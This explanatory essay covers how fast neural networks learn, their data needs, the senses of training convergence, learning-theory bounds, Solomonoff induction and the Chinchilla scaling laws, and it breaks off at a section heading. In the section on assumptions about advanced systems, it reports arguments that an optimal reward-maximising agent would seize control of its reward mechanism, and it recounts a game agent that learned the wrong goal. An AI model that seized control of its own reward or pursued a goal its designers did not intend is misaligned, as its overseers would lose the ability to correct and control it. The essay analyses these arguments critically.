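# How fast machine learning systems learn, how much data they need, and whether training reaches the best solution

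## What do learning speed, data cost and convergence mean, and who assumes what about them?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program improves at a task by adjusting itself to examples, or to the results of its own attempts, instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Nearly all of today's leading systems, including the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are neural networks. How quickly a network learns, how much data it needs, and how close it comes to the best possible result are separate properties that researchers measure differently. Many writers on the dangers of advanced AI make assumptions about all three, often without stating them.

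### How a network learns

A neural network is a large mathematical function built from simple units connected in layers. Each connection has a strength, called a weight or parameter, and the weights together determine the output for any given input. Training adjusts the weights to lower a number called the loss. For language models, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next (a token is a unit of text, on average a little less than a word). Suppose the input is "17 + 25 =" and the network gives a probability for every possible next token. At the start of training the weights are random, and the correct token, "42", gets a probability of perhaps 1 in 1,000. The loss is then −ln(0.001), or about 6.9. A probability of one half would give a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1 would give a loss of zero.

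Gradient descent lowers the loss step by step. For each weight, the training program computes how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight went up slightly. The list of all these slopes is the gradient. The program then moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

new weights = old weights − (step size × gradient)

After one such step, "42" might have a probability of 1 in 900 and a loss of 6.8. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, so the method is usually called *stochastic* gradient descent. A training run takes many steps. Nobody writes the rule for addition into the program. If the network learns to add, it is because weights that add produce a lower loss, over many different sums, than weights that guess.

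Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training a language model. It applies this procedure to a vast body of text, training the model to predict the next token. The text includes sums in receipts, school exercises and forum posts, and the model must use the same weights for these as for everything else in the collection. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. After "17 + 25 =" it may well write "42", but after "What is 17 + 25?" it may write another exercise, because lists of exercises are common in its training text.

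Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error. The model receives a problem, such as a word problem about someone who buys 17 apples and then 25 more, and writes out a complete attempt, called an episode or rollout. A checking program compares the final answer with 42 and gives a reward if it matches. A gradient step then makes attempts like the rewarded ones more likely. The model does not need worked solutions, but it has to succeed at least occasionally to earn any reward. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel notes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that one common method generates hundreds to thousands of rollouts for each task. Language models usually go through RL after pretraining. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, learned by RL alone, from games against itself.

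In-context learning does not change a model's weights. Suppose a user types "3 ★ 4 = 8, 10 ★ 5 = 16, 17 ★ 25 =". A model that continues with "43" has learned from two examples that the star means "add the numbers, then add one". This adaptation exists only in the network's computation on that input, so it does not carry over to a new conversation.

### Counting data and counting compute

Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) measures it as the smallest number of examples a method needs to reach a chosen performance threshold, R. If N(R) is that number, the learner with the lower N(R) is more sample-efficient. Which learner that is can depend on R, because one may need less data than another to become passable but more to become excellent.

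The amount of data a model needs also depends on what one counts. The model that understood the star used two examples, but it had also used its pretraining collection, which for current systems runs to billions or trillions of examples. Either count can be right. The small one covers the data needed to add a skill to a finished system, and the large one includes the data needed to build a system that can acquire skills that way. People who quote very different figures for the same model have sometimes counted from different starting points.

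Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train or run a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word more loosely for computing resources in general, and notes that it can also mean the chips or their speed in operations per second.

Training time is a separate measure from the amount of data or compute a system uses. AlphaZero mastered chess in only four hours of training, according to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* in the AI publication Transformer. This was possible because its practice games were simulated and required only compute. Such practice can run to potentially billions of attempts, so the short training time went together with a huge amount of experience. When data come from physical equipment, learning can take a long time even if it requires little data. *Challenges of Real-World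 Reinforcement Learning* describes systems in which a single control step lasts anywhere from an hour to several months. A learner that needed only fifty such steps would be very sample-efficient but might still take years.

### Three speeds

"AI learns fast" can be a statement about a training run, about a finished system, or about the industry.

Within one training run, speed means how quickly performance improves as the network works through its data, for example how quickly its loss on "17 + 25 =" falls from 6.9 towards zero. The natural units are tokens, episodes or FLOP, and days are suitable only when the hardware is fixed.

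Adaptation after training is how quickly a finished system copes with something it did not meet in training, such as the star. One way to adapt is in-context learning. Another is fine-tuning, a much shorter round of further training on narrower material, which, unlike in-context learning, changes the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that developers keep deployed systems current through repeated fine-tuning and access to databases of recent facts, instead of repeating all of pretraining. In continual learning, which is more demanding, the system would keep learning through lasting changes after its main training without losing earlier skills, much as an employee does in a new job.

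Improvement between generations is the change from one model developers offer to its successor, measured over calendar time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every seven months, and the pace since 2024 has been faster. This trend could occur at almost any level of sample efficiency, because developers can build a better model by giving more data and compute to a learner that is no more efficient than the last one. Patel suspects that much recent progress has come about this way. He thinks it is unclear whether sample efficiency in training has improved much over the last few years, while the data have become far broader and better.

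Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, studies how quickly AI might improve itself. His *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) separates a trained network from the learning algorithm that produced it, which helps to distinguish the speeds. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but the same algorithm can be run again on Go and produce a strong player. So somebody who reports that a method has mastered a new field may mean that one finished system adapted to it, or that developers started a new training run.

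### Four senses of convergence

When researchers say that training has converged, they mean that it has settled down, but they don't all mean that the same thing has settled, or in the same place.

The weakest claim of convergence is that the loss has stopped falling. Engineers can see this on a chart and often end a run because of it, but the weights may still be moving. *Stuck in a What?* (Lipton, 2016) presents evidence that, while the loss appeared to have converged, networks' weights were travelling long distances across flat regions of the space of possible weights. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues, 2022) starts from findings that the weights in practice often oscillate indefinitely.

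A stronger claim is that the gradient is zero or nearly zero. The weights have then reached a stationary point (also called a critical point), where a tiny change in any weight leaves the loss almost unchanged. This point may be a local minimum, but it may also be a saddle, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. A falling loss does not show that training is approaching a stationary point. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) examines runs whose step size is too large for them to settle at the sharp stationary points available, but whose loss still falls in the long run, with temporary rises.

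Training reaches the global optimum of its objective when no other setting of the weights would give a lower loss. For a smooth loss and freely adjustable weights, the gradient is zero at every global optimum, but also at many other points. In one experiment in *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (2024), a small network stopped improving before it had fitted its 8,000 training examples exactly. Further training with ever smaller steps hardly changed the loss, and the paper concludes that the network had converged to a "spurious stationary point".

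The last sense concerns the best solution to the task that people meant, which a network can miss even at the global optimum. The training objective rewards accurate prediction of the text. If 2 per cent of the training texts containing the sum 17 + 25 mistakenly give the answer as 41, the optimal network therefore gives "41" a probability of 2 per cent. Its average loss on this sum is about 0.098, the lowest any network can achieve, but it still gets the sum wrong one time in fifty if it picks its answers according to those probabilities.

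Faulty data are only one source of this gap. The training examples are a sample, and the weights that fit a sample best are generally not those that would do best on all the cases it represents. *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, illustrates this with a graph on which the error on the sample and the error on all cases have their minima at different points. Several solutions can also do equally well in training but differ later. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) recounts a well-known case from a video game, in which an agent was rewarded if and only if it collected a coin that usually lay at the end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level anyway. The reward was exactly what its designers wanted, but on the training levels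 it could hardly distinguish "get the coin" from "go to the end", so even a perfect score there would not have shown which one the agent had learned.

### Three assumptions about advanced systems

Some arguments about AI risk assume that an advanced system would need very little data. In the most famous example, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky writes in the story *That Alien Message* that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. Davidson's forecast is more modest. He grants that today's methods are "very data hungry", but expects AI systems that have become superhuman at AI research to design a learning algorithm that needs as many examples of a job as a human does, "or fewer".

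Another assumption is that an advanced system would master new domains in hours or days. Yudkowsky opens the numbered list in *AGI Ruin*, an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, with AlphaZero, which he says surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go "after a day or so" of playing against itself. He infers that human learning speed sets no upper limit for artificial general intelligence, and that events may unfold too quickly for people to react.

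The remaining assumption is that training ends at or near the optimum. It is usually made through a claim about the optimal policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Bengio and colleagues argue that, under mild assumptions, the policy with the highest long-run expected reward seizes control of the mechanism that issues the reward. They then call it plausible that a sufficiently intelligent agent with enough means would do so. Applying a result about the best policy to the policy an agent actually learns requires assuming that the learned policy is to some degree near-optimal, though the paper does not claim that training reaches the optimum exactly. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), which proves theorems about when optimal policies keep their options open, cautions that learned policies are rarely optimal. The assumption also appears in arguments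 for safety. Bengio and colleagues propose a system that would explain the world without acting in it, and they expect it to become safer with more compute because training would then come closer to the single optimal solution of its objective.

These assumptions are logically independent. AlphaZero learned in a short time but used a lot of data, while the learner that needs fifty months-long steps would be slow even though it needs little data. A program that works through every possible position of noughts and crosses ends up playing perfectly, however inefficient the method, but a learner that is fast and needs little data may converge on a strategy that is only good enough.

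A risk scenario may therefore depend on only one of these properties. A scenario in which an AI system surprises its operators within a week requires fast learning, but the system could have used a trillion simulated trials. An argument based on what an optimal policy would do requires the system's policy to be close to optimal, however long it takes to get there. A software intelligence explosion is a hypothesised loop in which AI improves AI software at an accelerating rate on roughly fixed hardware. It depends primarily on how quickly each generation improves on the last, and no generation has to be optimal at anything.

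## How little data could an ideal learner need?

A learner with unlimited computing power would still need data, because reasoning alone cannot determine which of many possible worlds it is in. Learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from examples, gives figures for how much data it would need, and these depend heavily on what the learner assumes before it sees any.

### Choosing from a finite list

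Suppose a learner has to sort emails into spam and non-spam. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of them a rule that gives an answer for every possible email. It then sees m emails with the correct answers and picks any rule that gets them all right. The following number of examples is enough:

m = (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

Here |H| is the number of hypotheses on the list and ln is the natural logarithm. The learner should be wrong about at most a fraction ε of new emails, and δ is the probability that it misses this target because of an unlucky sample. *Sample complexity for finite hypothesis classes* (Ngo, 2011) traces the theorem to the paper in which Leslie Valiant founded this branch of the field.

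Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove the formula in a few lines in *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014). A bad rule is one that is wrong about more than a fraction ε of all emails. It gets a random email right with probability below 1 − ε, and m random emails in a row with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Even if every rule on the list were bad, the probability that at least one got all m examples right would be at most |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

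For a list of 2^100 rules, with ε and δ both at 0.01, ln|H| is 69.3 and ln(1/δ) is 4.6, so m is 100 × 73.9, or about 7,400. That is a small number of emails for choosing among more than 10^30 rules. Each extra bit in a rule's description doubles the list but adds only about 69 examples to m. If a rule takes a billion bits to describe, however, ln|H| is 693 million and m is about 69 billion. A neural network with 62.5 million weights of 16 bits each takes a billion bits to describe, and today's leading language models are far larger.

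These numbers are enough whatever the emails look like, and a learner may need fewer. *Sharpening Occam's Razor* notes that the lower bounds come from a separate theorem. A crude lower bound follows from the fact that a yes-or-no answer can at best halve the list, so a learner that must always identify the one right rule among 2^100 needs at least 100 answers.

A preference for short rules can also save a lot of data. Suppose rules may be up to a billion bits long, but the right one takes only 100 bits. A learner that always picks the shortest rule consistent with its examples will never pick one longer than 100 bits. There are fewer than 2^101 rules of 100 bits or less, so about 7,500 examples are enough.

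The formula assumes that some hypothesis on the list is exactly right, and that new emails come from the same source as the old ones. If the best rule available is wrong about 20 per cent of emails, more data can only bring the learner's error rate close to 20 per cent. The formula also ignores how long the search takes. Checking 2^100 rules against a single email, at a billion rules per second, would take about 40 trillion years. *Occam's razor* (1987) proves that learning is feasible in a reasonable time wherever there is a fast method for finding a nearly shortest rule that fits, but for many problems nobody knows such a method. Whether gradient descent would find such a rule is a separate question.

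### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a learner whose list of hypotheses contains every possible computer program. It sees a sequence of 0s and 1s, one at a time, and gives a probability for each next bit. Any text or film can be encoded as such a sequence.

The learner starts from a prior, which weights each program by its plausibility before any data arrive. A program's weight halves with each additional bit of length, so a 10-bit program starts at about one in a thousand and a 20-bit program at about one in a million. If the sequence begins 01010101, the programs "repeat 01 for ever" and "print 01010101, then only zeros" both remain possible, but the second is longer, so it has less weight in the next prediction.

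The total error of this method is finite, even over an endless sequence. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) gives the theorem, which Solomonoff proved in 1978:

expected sum of (predicted probability − true probability)² ≤ K × ln 2 / 2

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. If K is 100, the sum of squared errors is at most about 35 on average. The learner's probabilities could then be off by 0.1 about 3,500 times, after which they would have to be almost exactly right forever. For sequences without any randomness, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a limit of about 1.4 wrong guesses per bit of the generating program. If that program is 100 bits long, the learner makes at most about 140 wrong guesses. Neither bound limits when errors happen, so some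 may come very late.

In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) also derives a guarantee for such weighted mixtures that holds whatever produced the data. The probability a mixture gives a sequence is at least w times the probability any member gives it, where w is that member's weight. If loss is the negative logarithm of probability, as it is for language models, the mixture's total loss exceeds the member's by at most −log w. For a member with weight 2^−100, the extra loss is at most 100 bits over the whole sequence.

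No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the essential argument in 1963, against a different research programme, and Sterkenburg gives a short version. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by repeatedly choosing as the next bit whichever value the predictor assigns the lower probability. A computer can generate this sequence, yet the predictor never gives the true next bit a probability above one half. Every computable predictor therefore fails to learn some computable pattern. Programs can approximate Solomonoff's predictions, but a later approximation is not guaranteed to be more accurate than an earlier one. Getting an answer requires stopping at some point, and a computable rule for stopping turns the method into an ordinary program, to which Putnam's argument applies.

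The choice of programming language is another difficulty. Translating programs from one language to another adds a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters with a lot of data but can matter a great deal with little, because a theory that is short in one language may be long in another. Sterkenburg writes that when two learners use different languages, the ratio between the probabilities they assign to the same sequence "can be literally anything".

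### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems concern learners that can assume nothing about their data. If all 2,048 sequences of eleven bits are equally likely, the first ten bits leave two equally likely sequences, one ending in 0 and one in 1. Every method of predicting the last bit is then right half the time, even one that always predicts the opposite of the apparent pattern. *Understanding Machine Learning* states more generally that without prior assumptions about the source of the data, no algorithm can guarantee a predictor as good as the best possible one.

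In practice, learners whose assumptions suit the data still do better than others, because real data, such as emails or the motion of falling apples, is nothing like a random draw from all conceivable sequences. The theorems therefore do not rule out a system that learns every task people care about from less data than people need, but they do imply that part of its success would come from assumptions that fit the world, as part of human success does.

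Solomonoff induction also assumes something about the data, which is that a computable process generates it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) discusses why the method appears to be an exception. Sterkenburg grants that the assumption is very general but still counts it as a restriction. On fair coin flips, Solomonoff's learner does no better than any other learner.

### Three frames of a falling apple

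*That Alien Message*, a 2008 story by Yudkowsky, uses Solomonoff induction as its standard for what is possible. In it, a humanity with many Einsteins receives a picture from another universe every ten years through flickering stars. After the first picture, which contains about four million bits, two theories of the other universe's physics remain. The first 128 bits of the second picture refute one theory, and the third picture forces a major revision of the other. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently.

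Yudkowsky writes that by the third webcam frame, a Bayesian superintelligence (one that updates the probabilities of its hypotheses by probability theory) would have general relativity as "still a hypothesis under direct consideration", perhaps ranked below Newtonian mechanics. He does not write that it would have established the theory. He also lists limits: a bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, repetition adds nothing, and a bit is no evidence about anything with which it is uncorrelated.

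The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, replied in 2023 that this last limit is the important one. He accepts that the first few frames are very informative. A superintelligence could infer solid three-dimensional objects from the way patterns shift across the apple, and it could suspect acceleration from three frames. After that, new frames quickly become less informative, because frame 21 mostly repeats the first 20. A large amount of data can also contain almost no information, as in a 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on.

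Hardly any of the information in the frames bears on why the apple falls. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton. titotal puts the force of a gentle breeze on an apple at 0.02 newtons. In ten seconds the attraction would move each apple by about a nanometre. titotal's figure for this movement, the width of an atom, is about ten times too small, but no webcam could detect either distance. The frames are equally consistent with a camera in an accelerating spaceship, or with ground that pulls on everything with a constant force. To explain the fall, Newton's theory needs an unseen body some 10^25 times heavier than anything in view. The evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton came from a slight drift in Mercury's orbit and from the bending of starlight near the Sun, observed during an eclipse, and the frames would show neither.

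Bayes' rule makes the argument exact:

odds after the frames = odds before × (probability of the frames under relativity / probability of the frames under Newton)

If both theories predict the same pixels, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, at any resolution. The pictures in titotal's essay illustrate this, because both are computer graphics made with code that contains neither theory of gravity. *When is a System Discoverable from Data?* (2025) proves a related result for certain non-chaotic systems, in which different mathematical models generate identical motion, so longer observation cannot single out the true model. Observation can identify the true model of chaotic systems such as the Lorenz attractor, a simplified model of convection.

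titotal is arguing against a stronger claim than the one in the story. He reads the passage as meaning that the superintelligence would *deduce* the theories and give them substantial probability, and he acknowledges that other readings are possible. On the weakest reading, Yudkowsky is right for a trivial reason: a learner that considers every program gives general relativity some weight before it has seen any frame at all. The interesting question is how much weight, and since the frames do not separate the two theories, the answer depends on the prior. If relativity took 30 more bits to write down than Newton's theory, the odds against it would be about a billion to one.

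The best defence in the comments on titotal's essay is that Newton's theory seems simpler to people because they learn it first and find it easier to calculate with, while Solomonoff's prior ignores how much calculation a theory requires. Einstein's field equations are very short in the language of curved spaces, and a mind used to that language might find them at least as natural as Newton's law. Another defender estimated that the basic laws of physics would fit into less than a kilobyte, while a picture can hold megabytes.

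I find this defence persuasive on simplicity, but it leaves a gap.

The laws alone do not predict any pixels. A complete hypothesis must also describe the camera, the planet and the apple, and another commenter pointed out that this description would be much longer than the laws. A prior that penalises total length could then favour odd laws of physics with a simple description of the camera. The person who defended relativity's simplicity explicitly declined to defend the three-frame claim.

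These objections do not refute Yudkowsky's broader point that the theoretical limit lies far above human performance. titotal expects that, given the same information, an AI could derive the laws of physics much faster than people did, but he objects that this information came from experiments designed to isolate one variable at a time. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure against draughts to measure the gravitational attraction between two objects, and an AI could not replace that apparatus by thinking longer about webcam footage.

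### When unlimited data are not enough

More data of the right kind would settle the question of the apple, but for some problems even unlimited data does not guarantee success. Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko (2024) study such problems in *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails*. They consider systems that move from one state to the next by a fixed but unknown rule. The learner can see any number of exact before-and-after pairs and must find the system's spectrum, roughly the set of frequencies and rates of growth or decay that make up the system's behaviour.

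For two broad classes of systems, there is a proof that no algorithm converges to the correct spectrum for every system in the class as it receives more data. No randomised algorithm can guarantee a probability of success above 50 per cent. The proof constructs counterexamples by altering systems in ways that fit the data but change the spectrum. In one class, averages can converge arbitrarily slowly, so the learner cannot tell when it has enough data. In the other, it cannot reliably distinguish temporary behaviour from long-term behaviour. Faster computers and better sampling do not help with either problem.

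The theorem covers only methods that must work for a whole class of systems and that approach the answer through a single limit, with everything growing together. This is narrower than the University of Cambridge's announcement, which said the result shows that AI cannot reliably solve some problems "no matter how much data it’s given". The paper proves that a learner can succeed for all continuous systems in the paper's setting if it takes three limits in succession, for example by letting the number of observations go to infinity before it increases the number of quantities measured. This is more a mathematical possibility than a practical recipe, because no learner can complete the first infinite step. Both the paper and the announcement suggest that similar instability may help explain why chatbots make things up, but this is a conjecture that the theorems do not establish.

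Assumptions can make learning possible here too. If the system preserves volume as it evolves, like an idealised machine without friction, and the learner is given the smoothness of the unknown rule, a single limit suffices and the algorithm can bound its own error. Colbrook and colleagues also used their error bounds to discard spurious patterns in satellite records of Arctic sea ice. Their forecasting model trained in under a second on a laptop and, at lead times of more than a month, predicted the ice edge more accurately than IceNet, a neural network with 44 million weights that takes over a day to train on a graphics processor.

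## How much data and compute does a language model need, and can the need be cut?

Nobody can build Solomonoff's ideal learner, so only experiments can show how much data real language models need. Researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, record each model's final loss, and fit a formula to the results. They use this formula, called a scaling law, to predict the loss of expensive models before deciding whether to train them.

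### The terms of the scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed the best-known scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants chosen to fit the measured losses.

E is the loss of a perfect predictor. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. After "I bought 17", for example, the next word could be "apples", "pears" or "shares". A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, however well the model is trained. B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text.

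Both extra losses are power laws, so each doubling of the data divides the data term by the same factor. If β is 0.366, that factor is 2^0.366, or about 1.29, and halving the term takes about 6.7 times as much data.

Training a language model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must be trained on less text. A model is compute-optimal if no other combination of model size and amount of text would give a lower loss for the same compute.

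In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that loss falls predictably as models get larger, over many orders of magnitude in size. They recommended that a developer with ten times as much compute make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Many of the large models that followed had well over 100 billion parameters but were trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and found that parameters and data should grow by equal factors, about 3.2 each for ten times the compute. They attribute the disagreement with Kaplan's team partly to the schedule for reducing the step size during training. Kaplan's team used a schedule of the same length for every run and estimated the losses for smaller amounts of data from partway through. Those losses were higher than shorter runs would have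 reached with a schedule matched to their length. Many of Kaplan's models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

DeepMind then tested the new recommendation. Its model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens. Using the same amount of compute, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a large range of tests and took less compute to run.

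### Better constants, and what ten times more data buys

Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the position and colour of dots in a published figure. The published formula did not fit them well. One reason was rounding. The other was that the program that searched for the best constants had stopped too early, because of a badly scaled setting, as Hoffmann's team has confirmed. The new constants are noticeably different:

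| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Best tokens per parameter for Chinchilla's compute | about 70 | about 20 |

The re-fit resolved a conflict among the results from Hoffmann's team. The old constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, but the team's two other methods pointed to about 20, and the team trained Chinchilla at roughly that ratio.

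With the re-fitted constants, the formula gives Chinchilla a loss of

1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 = 1.974

Gopher's loss works out to 1.817 + 0.050 + 0.132 = 2.000. Its larger size lowered the loss by 0.031, but its smaller amount of data raised it by 0.057.

If DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 14 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion, the data term would have fallen from 0.075 to 0.032, and the loss from 1.974 to 1.931. Training would have taken ten times as much compute. The model's typical probability for the correct next token (the geometric mean) would have risen from 13.9 to 14.5 per cent. A perfect predictor would reach 16.2 per cent. Another tenfold increase in data, to 140 trillion tokens, would lower the loss by only a further 0.018.

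Small changes in loss can still matter, since Gopher and Chinchilla differed by only 0.026. But the example shows how steeply the data and compute needed for further improvement rise if the learning method stays the same.

The recommendation of about 20 tokens per parameter has held up well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original paper's parameter counts were ambiguous, with interpretations differing by up to 15.2 per cent, but that this hardly affected the ratio. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reanalysed the same published figure and again found that parameters and data should grow about equally. It estimated the uncertainty in the exponent governing this split to be more than forty times what Hoffmann's team had reported.

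Predictions far beyond the measured range are much less reliable. For each of four sets of real training runs, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked for constants that fitted the data at least as well as those from the standard method. They then extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The predicted compute needed to reach a given loss differed between curves by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. Part of this spread comes from imperfect fitting, but better fitting does not always remove it. On an artificial data set, two fits, both provably within 1 per cent of the best possible, differed by a factor of about 75.

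The formula's constants also depend on the kind of text used for training. The formula counts every token equally, regardless of quality, but a 2024 study by Bi and others, cited by Besiroglu and colleagues, found that the best number of tokens per parameter was lower for higher-quality data.

### Unlimited parameters

Larger models reach a given loss with less data, but the formula implies a limit on how much data even an enormous model could save.

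A compute-optimal model is at a point where slightly more parameters and correspondingly less data would leave the loss unchanged. Since compute depends on N × D, one per cent more parameters must go with one per cent less data. The first change lowers the loss by α × A/N^α per cent of one unit, and the second raises it by β × B/D^β per cent of one unit. At the optimum these are equal:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

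The parameter term is therefore β/α times the data term, and together they come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. With unlimited parameters, the parameter term vanishes. The data term can then grow until it alone equals the old total, which happens at a smaller amount of data, D′:

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

Solving for the saving gives

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

Enlarging a compute-optimal model can reduce the data needed to reach the same loss by a factor of at most about 8.5 with the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues, or about 7.1 with the re-fit. With the re-fit, an infinitely large model trained on about 200 billion tokens could match the loss of a compute-optimal model trained on 1.4 trillion.

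Patel's figure of "~10" on the Dwarkesh Podcast is slightly high, but his argument still holds. He puts the human advantage in sample efficiency at thousands to millions of times, and a factor of 7, 8.5 or 10 would leave most of that unexplained. Moderate errors in the constants don't change this. If both exponents move up or down by one standard error, the re-fitted factor ranges from about 6.4 to 8. In a harsher test, Schaeffer and colleagues added up to 40 million parameters to every model's count, or subtracted as many, even though the smallest model had only 42 million. α then ranged from about 0.2 to 0.48, which corresponds to factors from roughly 17 down to 5.

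The choice of starting model matters more. Patel specifies a compute-optimal model, but developers often train smaller models on far more text because small models are cheaper to run. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 16 trillion tokens, or 2,000 tokens per parameter, the parameter term is 0.173 and the data term is only 0.031. An infinitely large model could match its loss with about 90 billion tokens, about 175 times fewer. Most of the smaller model's training text made up for its size, so its token count greatly overstates how much text today's methods need to reach that loss.

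Stretching the formula to infinity also relies on several assumptions. It adds the two terms separately, so extra parameters never make data more or less useful. Kaplan's formula, which Mlodozeniec and Frei quote, combines them differently:

L = (A_N/N^(α_N/α_D) + A_D/D)^α_D

The same derivation then gives a saving of 1 + α_D/α_N, which is only 2 if the two exponents are equal.

Another assumption is that a huge model can learn from little data without overfitting, which means fitting the training text so closely that predictions on new text get worse. Besiroglu and colleagues left five training runs out of their main fit because the losses were unusually high, up to 70 per cent above those of other models with similar compute. These runs had the fewest tokens per parameter, under 0.4, and an infinitely large model would have practically none. The real saving from extra parameters may therefore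 be smaller than a factor of 7 with ordinary training methods. Better methods could change the limit, since the formula describes only the method that produced its data.

### From loss to skills

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it can fall because a model has become better at arithmetic or because it has become better at predicting cookie notices. A forecast of the loss is therefore only a first step towards predicting what the model will be able to do.

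Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, offer a useful way to think about the second step. They borrow a method from school testing that gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty z. In its simplest version, the probability of a correct answer is

1/(1 + e^−(θ − z))

In their data, ability (θ) rises about linearly with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute raises θ by the same amount. Suppose that amount is 2 and a question has a difficulty of 5. Models with abilities of 1, 3, 5 and 7 will answer it correctly 2, 12, 50 and 88 per cent of the time. Ability rises steadily across the four models, but someone who saw only the first two results could easily think the skill was out of reach.

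The forecasts depend on difficulty values that come from earlier models' answers, so the method works for established tests but cannot forecast a skill that nobody has yet measured. It also failed on three of the study's ten tests, where nearly all questions were about equally difficult and so did little to separate stronger models from weaker ones. The study covered 6,612 saved versions of models, none with more than about a billion parameters.

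The paper's main contribution is a way to measure scaling with 50 questions per test instead of thousands. This cuts the number of questions by more than 99 per cent. Researchers still have to train the models that answer them, although Stanford HAI's *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained* (2026) describes the method as a large reduction in training demands.

Other evidence suggests that many skills have no simple trend. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of how loss relates to performance. Only 18 (39 per cent) improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear pattern or showed no trend. Which of two collections of training text seemed better for a task could also depend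 on the text the researchers used to measure the loss.

Some of this irregularity comes from the experiments rather than the skills. One test of common sense showed an irregular trend in one set of models and a regular one in another. A reading test appeared to have no trend in one study only because the models were too similar in loss. Lourie and colleagues themselves say that better techniques may overcome the problem. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports a more encouraging finding by Mayilvahanan and others, that models with the same pretraining data and the same loss have similar capabilities, even if their size, architecture or training settings differ.

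Using synthetic text to save data changes what a model trains on, so a lower loss is weaker evidence of greater skill than it would be with the original text. Experiments with such methods need to test skills directly.

### The limited stock of text

Each year, the amount of web data grows by 3 per cent while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold, according to 2024 estimates by Villalobos, Sevilla and others cited in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025).

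If developers kept their models compute-optimal, fourfold annual growth in compute would double both parameters and data every year. Demand for text would then quickly exceed any realistic supply. Even if there were ten times more usable text than estimated, it would run out only about three and a half years later. Patel says that frontier models already train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

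Developers can still make progress when fresh text is scarce, but they must get more out of each token, use text from new sources or generate text themselves.

### Repeating the same text

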